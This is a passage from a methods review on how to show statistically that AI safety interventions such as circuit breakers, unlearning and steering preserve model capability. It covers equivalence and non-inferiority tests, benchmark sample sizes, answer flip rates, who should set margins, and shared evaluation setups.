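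The best-supported figure for the released checkpoint is a loss of about half a point on MMLU, which two teams found with different setups. The evidence for circuit breakers as a method comes from three training runs with different data, one of which produced a noticeably larger loss. Estimating the variation between runs would require repeating the original recipe with several random seeds. This would take little compute, since Zou and colleagues' training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

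## Showing preservation with equivalence tests and shared setups

Two teams each found that the released circuit-breaker model lost about half a point on MMLU, and at a 14% flip rate neither loss was statistically significant. A paper could truthfully report "no significant drop", but it could also report that for a badly damaged model tested on too few questions. At that flip rate, even a four-point loss on HumanEval is not significant, because the standard error is 2.9 points. To show that a safety method preserves capability, researchers have to assume that the loss is too large and test whether the data reject that assumption.

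### Equivalence and non-inferiority

The equivalence margin, $m$, is the largest difference that counts as negligible. Researchers should fix it before they see the results. Two models are equivalent if the true change is between $-m$ and $+m$. The changed model is non-inferior if the true change is above $-m$, so non-inferiority allows a gain of any size.

The usual procedure for equivalence is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the true change is $-m$ or lower, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it is $+m$ or higher. At the 5% level, both succeed if

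$$\frac{d+m}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m-d}{\text{SE}} > 1.645$$

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval, $d \pm 1.645\,\text{SE}$, to lie inside the margin. A non-inferiority test uses only the first condition. The next table applies a two-point margin to four results, assuming a flip rate of 14% and the full set of questions.

| Result | $d$ | 90% interval | Significant change (two-sided, 5%) | Equivalent within two points |
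|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, MMLU | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Invented, HumanEval | 0.0 | −4.8 to +4.8 | No | Not shown |
| Circuit breakers, original, MMLU | −0.6 | −1.1 to −0.1 | No | Yes |
| Circuit breakers, retrained for *AnchorRep*, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.1 to −1.1 | Yes | Not shown |

A change can be statistically significant and still be small enough to ignore, as in the first row. In a real case reported by Gringras, one way of running models as agents changed safety scores significantly (p = 0.017) but by less than a two-point margin. In the second row, by contrast, the two HumanEval scores are identical, but the test can't rule out a loss of more than four points.

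A model can fail a non-inferiority test even when its observed loss is inside the margin. Yin and colleagues describe unlearning as leaving MMLU "essentially intact" because nearly every score stayed within two points of the original. With a two-point margin and a 14% flip rate, the test would require an observed loss below about 1.5 points.

### How many questions a test needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions. With the flip rate $f$ and the margin $m$ written as proportions, it is

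$$n = \left(\frac{2.4865\sqrt{f}}{m}\right)^2$$

The factor 2.4865 is the sum of 1.645 and 0.842. The first term limits the chance of wrongly passing a model to 5%, and the second is meant to give a model with no true change an 80% chance of passing. For MMLU, with a 14% flip rate and a two-point margin, the formula gives 2,164 questions. A one-point margin requires four times as many, 8,656.

Singh uses the formula for equivalence, but it gives 80% power only for non-inferiority. In an equivalence test of this size, an unchanged model has a 20% chance of failing at each limit, so it passes only 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% requires a factor of 2.926 in the formula, which means 39% more questions. The next table gives the number of questions for each test, using the median flip rates that Singh found for compressed models and a two-point margin unless stated otherwise.

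| Benchmark | Flip rate | Non-inferiority | Equivalence | Questions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14% | 2,164 | 2,998 | 14,042 |
| MMLU, one-point margin | 14% | 8,656 | 11,990 | 14,042 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 | 1,319 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 | 198 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions, because the number needed depends on how many answers change, not on difficulty. The correction matters most for GSM8K, whose test set is large enough to test for non-inferiority but too small to test for equivalence.

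HumanEval has only 164 problems, which limits how small a margin it can support. Singh has no measured flip rate for it. If we assume 10%, the smallest margin for non-inferiority is $2.4865 \times \sqrt{0.10/164}$, or about 6 points, and the smallest for equivalence is about 7. HumanEval alone therefore can't show that a safety method preserves programming ability to within two points.

These numbers hold only if the true change is zero. If the true loss is $\delta$, $m - \delta$ replaces $m$ in the non-inferiority formula. With a two-point margin on MMLU, a true loss of one point raises the requirement from 2,164 questions to 8,656, and a true loss of 1.5 points raises it to about 34,600, more than twice the size of the benchmark. A method whose true loss is acceptable but close to the margin will usually fail the test.

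A claim about general capability also needs more than one benchmark, since MMLU can miss a large loss in instruction following. If the claim requires a pass on every benchmark, you don't need to correct for multiple testing, because one failure blocks the claim. But passing all of them is harder, since a model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

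### An audit of compressed models

Singh's main subject is compression, mostly quantisation. Developers often describe compressed models as "near-lossless", much as safety papers say that capability is preserved. Singh used public records of individual answers to assemble 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median flip rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had still changed in 128 of them.

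The fivefold ratio depends heavily on the number of questions, and many of the comparisons use few, such as those on a single MMLU subject. If flips are equally likely in both directions, a 12% flip rate on 100 questions gives a median accuracy change of 2.3 points by chance alone, again a ratio of about five. On the full MMLU, the median change would be 0.2 points and the ratio about 60. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much damage compression does.

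The comparisons come from two sources:

| | Community-made versions of 2023 models | One vendor's versions of Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Equivalent within two points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because a few results were both equivalent and significantly different. The newer models changed far fewer answers, but an even larger share of their results were inconclusive.

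Singh then audited 17 published claims from research papers, model cards and software documentation that a compressed model was as good as its original. Sixteen met the inclusion rules, which Singh had fixed in advance. None of the 16 sources had declared a margin before testing. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave the measured result rather than a margin. None had released per-item outputs for the benchmarks behind its claim, although three had released them for other benchmarks.

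Five of the 16 reported too little for a numerical check. For the other 11, Singh estimated the flip rate from similar models and applied a two-point margin. Ten of them used enough questions. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method, used 1,838 questions but needed an estimated 2,010, though 1,838 would have been enough if the flip rate were slightly lower. Since these requirements use the smaller factor, more of the 11 might fall short of 80% power for equivalence. The audit doesn't show that any of the claims is false, and 16 sources are too few to represent the field.

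Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should do five things:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate beside the net change.
4. Compare the number of questions used with the number required.
5. Release the per-item outputs.

The last item is the easiest to provide, since the outputs for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes. It also exposes errors that can't be seen in the scores. Singh found that, for some pairs on a public leaderboard, the original and compressed models had answered entirely different sets of questions.

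### From compression to safety methods

The tests and the reporting standard apply to safety methods with little change, but the flip rates may differ. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested one safety intervention. They steered Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer harmful tool calls, such as rejecting job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and then gave it 914 legitimate tool-use tasks. Steering turned 35 right answers into wrong ones and 12 wrong answers into right ones, which is a flip rate of 5.1% and a net loss of 2.5 points. If the tasks are independent, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −3.7 to −1.3 points, so the steered model is non-inferior at a five-point margin but not at a two-point one. Readers can calculate this interval only because the paper reports the flips in each direction.

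Safety methods are meant to change some answers, unlike compression, where every changed answer is a side effect. Researchers should therefore decide before testing which questions a method is meant to affect, and apply the equivalence margin to the rest. For a biothreat filter, the rest could be the MMLU subjects outside biology.

An intervention that does nothing would pass any equivalence test on capability, so the same checkpoint, at the same steering strength or stopping point, must also show a clear improvement in safety. A non-inferiority test usually suits capability better, since few developers would object to a gain. An unexpectedly large gain is still worth investigating because it may be a sign of a fault in the setup, as the 0.76-point rise on MT-Bench for circuit breakers probably was.

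As with circuit breakers, results for one trained model are weak evidence about the method. Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ on four models and two benchmarks. Each method uses a sample of text to decide how to compress the weights, and Singh repeated the compression with five different samples. In five of the eight model-benchmark pairs, the method that scored higher depended on the sample. On MMLU, changing the sample affected accuracy more than choosing different questions would.

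Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting observations from one run as independent. The paper's example is a network simulation that produces a million packets but is still one experiment. Similarly, 14,042 MMLU answers from one safety-trained model describe one training run. If the capability losses from three training runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, that variation alone makes the 90% interval for the method's average loss extend about 0.7 points each way.

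### Who should set the margin

The team that proposes a safety method has an interest in a generous margin. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) describes how regulators handle the same conflict of interest. The regulator sets a limit on harm, called the protection goal, and a company seeking approval has to show that its product stays below it. This is harder to show with an imprecise study, so the company has a reason to run a larger one. The paper criticises an alternative test that measures harm from the lower end of the control group's confidence interval instead of from its average. That test effectively relaxes the limit, and does so most when the data are least precise.

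No regulator sets the margin for capability loss. Developers who would use the method could set it, or a benchmark's maintainers could publish one for everyone. Either would be more credible than a margin chosen by the researchers proposing the method, though they can still choose well if they give a reason in advance. Gringras used two points as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision, and added margins of one, three and five points to check whether the conclusions depended on that choice.

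Margins from other fields are a poor guide. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its two-point margin for accuracy with margins of 8 and 3.5 points in two medical trials, but a smaller margin isn't necessarily stricter in any useful sense. The 8-point margin applied to how often patients needed further treatment in a trial of lower doses and shorter courses. Whether that margin is acceptable depends on the benefits of taking less medicine. A capability margin should likewise depend on how much safety the developer gains.

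The starting score matters too, since a two-point loss doubles the errors of a model that starts at 98% accuracy. For models near the top of a benchmark, a margin on the relative increase in errors may be easier to justify than one in percentage points.

A margin also has to be smaller than the effect it is meant to exclude. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested for equivalence within five points, but its threshold for a meaningful effect was also five points. The paper acknowledges that passing this test does not rule out an effect of that size. It used 5,000 questions but did not link each model's answers across conditions, so it could not run a paired test and instead compared averages from three runs.

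Many safety papers set an informal limit on capability loss and use it to choose a checkpoint. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a checkpoint was acceptable if its score on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. Bonás and colleagues allowed a drop of up to five points on 86 tool-use tasks when they chose the strength of their steering. They note that this does not establish non-inferiority. At a flip rate of 5%, a model would have to show no net loss on 86 tasks to pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. They then measured the loss on the 914 separate tasks, so that the model was not judged on the results used to select it.

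### Margins chosen after the results

Bonás and colleagues also tested whether two ways of finding a steering direction had equivalent effects on harmful tool calls. A reviewer suggested a seven-point margin after the main results were known. All five intervals fell inside it, but the widest reached −5.5 points, so the test would have failed with a five-point margin. The paper labels the test exploratory and says that nobody had established seven points as negligible. Without such a warning, readers could not tell this result from one with a margin fixed in advance.

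Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, avoids choosing a margin. The study altered models' internal computations and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones no better than guessing, with a score of 0.5007 where chance is 0.5. Ferrara reports the tightest margin that the data support, 0.15 percentage points. For a capability change, the equivalent figure is

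$$m_{\min} = |d| + 1.645\,\text{SE}$$

This gives 1.5 points for the invented one-point loss on MMLU and 4.8 points for the unchanged HumanEval score. A small or noisy test produces a wide margin, so authors can't benefit from imprecision.

Even the tightest margin does not establish whether the loss is acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins "exclusion bounds" for this reason, and treats a wide one as inconclusive. Researchers can also make the bound look better by reporting only the most favourable of several training runs.

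Papers can report both the margin they declared and the smallest margin within which the results are equivalent. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) declared a five-point margin for comparing systems on 635 rules. One system was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin, but equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only within seven points, which the paper calls near-parity rather than a match. Readers with a stricter or looser requirement can use the reported bound, while the declared margin prevents researchers from calling every outcome a success.

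### Removing differences in setup

Equivalence tests account for chance error, but they do not make results from different setups comparable. The most direct remedy is to run the original models and many teams' released checkpoints in one harness, with the same prompts and scoring rules. Because the weights stay the same, the results still reflect how carefully each team tuned its method.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) went further and ran the training themselves. They implemented eight unlearning methods in one framework, gave each 27 tuning trials, and scored the results with ten metrics on TOFU. Equal tuning reduces the risk that a team neglects its rivals' methods, though a poor implementation can still put one at a disadvantage. With utility scaled so that the model scores 1.00 before unlearning, it scored 1.00 after SimNPO and 0.61 after RMU. These figures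 combine TOFU's utility measure with fluency, so they can't be converted into points on MMLU.

Even within this one framework, the ranking depended on how the team combined the metrics. Under the harmonic mean, SimNPO came first and GradDiff came last, because GradDiff's privacy score was almost zero even though its forgetting score was the best. The team released more than 450 checkpoints, and the framework can run lm-eval, so other researchers could measure many of the missing capability losses without training new models.

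A shared framework doesn't make a small test more precise. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the shared-framework approach to models that process images. One method lowered the MMBench score from 80% to 78% but the VQAv2 score from 79.2% to 53.6%. Most of the scores in the paper's table are multiples of two points, which suggests tests of about 50 questions. At a 10% flip rate, the smallest non-inferiority margin that 50 questions can support is about 11 points.

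Researchers can also keep the model and data fixed and vary only the training objective. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey et al., 2026) compared six objectives this way. After 800,000 tokens of training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.5% with inoculation prompting and 60.0% with ORPO. Jailbreak success rates were similar, at 9.3% and 8.7%. The 13.5-point gap in scores can't come from a different base model or benchmark.

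This result might partly come from the fixed training settings, because a learning rate that suits one objective may not suit another. Dorna and colleagues instead tuned each method's settings separately, with equal effort. The training data also differed slightly, since ORPO learned from unsafe answers that some other objectives never used. Because the models trained on GSM8K problems, their scores show how much each objective helped them learn that task, not how much general ability they lost.

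### Testing many setups at once

Running both models in more than one setup can show whether the difference between them depends on the setup. A crossed design tests both models in every combination of, for example, prompt and inference engine. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, since running one model on all of MMLU with 100 prompts means generating 1.4 million answers.

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce this cost with a method called PromptEval. It collects answers for a small sample of prompt–question pairs, balanced so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often. In its simplest form, it then estimates how helpful each prompt is, $\theta_i$, and how difficult each question is, $\beta_j$, from

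$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The fitted model predicts the missing answers, and averaging the observed and predicted results gives a score for each prompt. For MMLU, Polo and colleagues could estimate how scores were distributed over 100 prompts from about 28,000 answers, as many as two ordinary evaluations require. The median describes typical performance, and the low end describes what an inexperienced user might get.

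Applying PromptEval separately before and after a safety intervention would show whether the whole distribution of scores had shifted. But Polo and colleagues designed it to estimate scores, not small differences between them, and its errors could be as large as a one-point loss. Researchers would first need to check it on models with complete results.

If only the average loss matters, researchers can use a simpler design: assign each question at random to one of 30 combinations of ten prompts and three engines, and use the same combination for both models. This takes no more answers than an ordinary comparison. At a 14% flip rate on MMLU, the standard error of the average loss over these combinations is still 0.32 points. Each combination would have only about 470 questions and a standard error of 1.7 points, so the design could reveal a serious fault in one setup but not small differences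 in loss between setups.

### The risk of sharing one setup

If every paper used the same prompt, harness and engine, their results would be much easier to compare, but any fault in that setup would affect them all. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting answers raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies. If the stricter rule became standard and safety training made answers easier to extract, every paper would underestimate the loss in mathematical ability. The papers would agree, so $\hat{\tau}$ would be small, and neither a meta-regression nor a funnel plot could reveal the problem.

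If papers used different setups, a fault in one setup would affect only some of them. Their results would then disagree more, which would give analysts a reason to look for the cause. A sensible compromise is for every paper to report results from one common setup and at least one other that differs in scoring path or prompt. If the papers also release the full text of the models' replies, anyone who later finds a fault in the scoring rule can correct all the results without running the models again.
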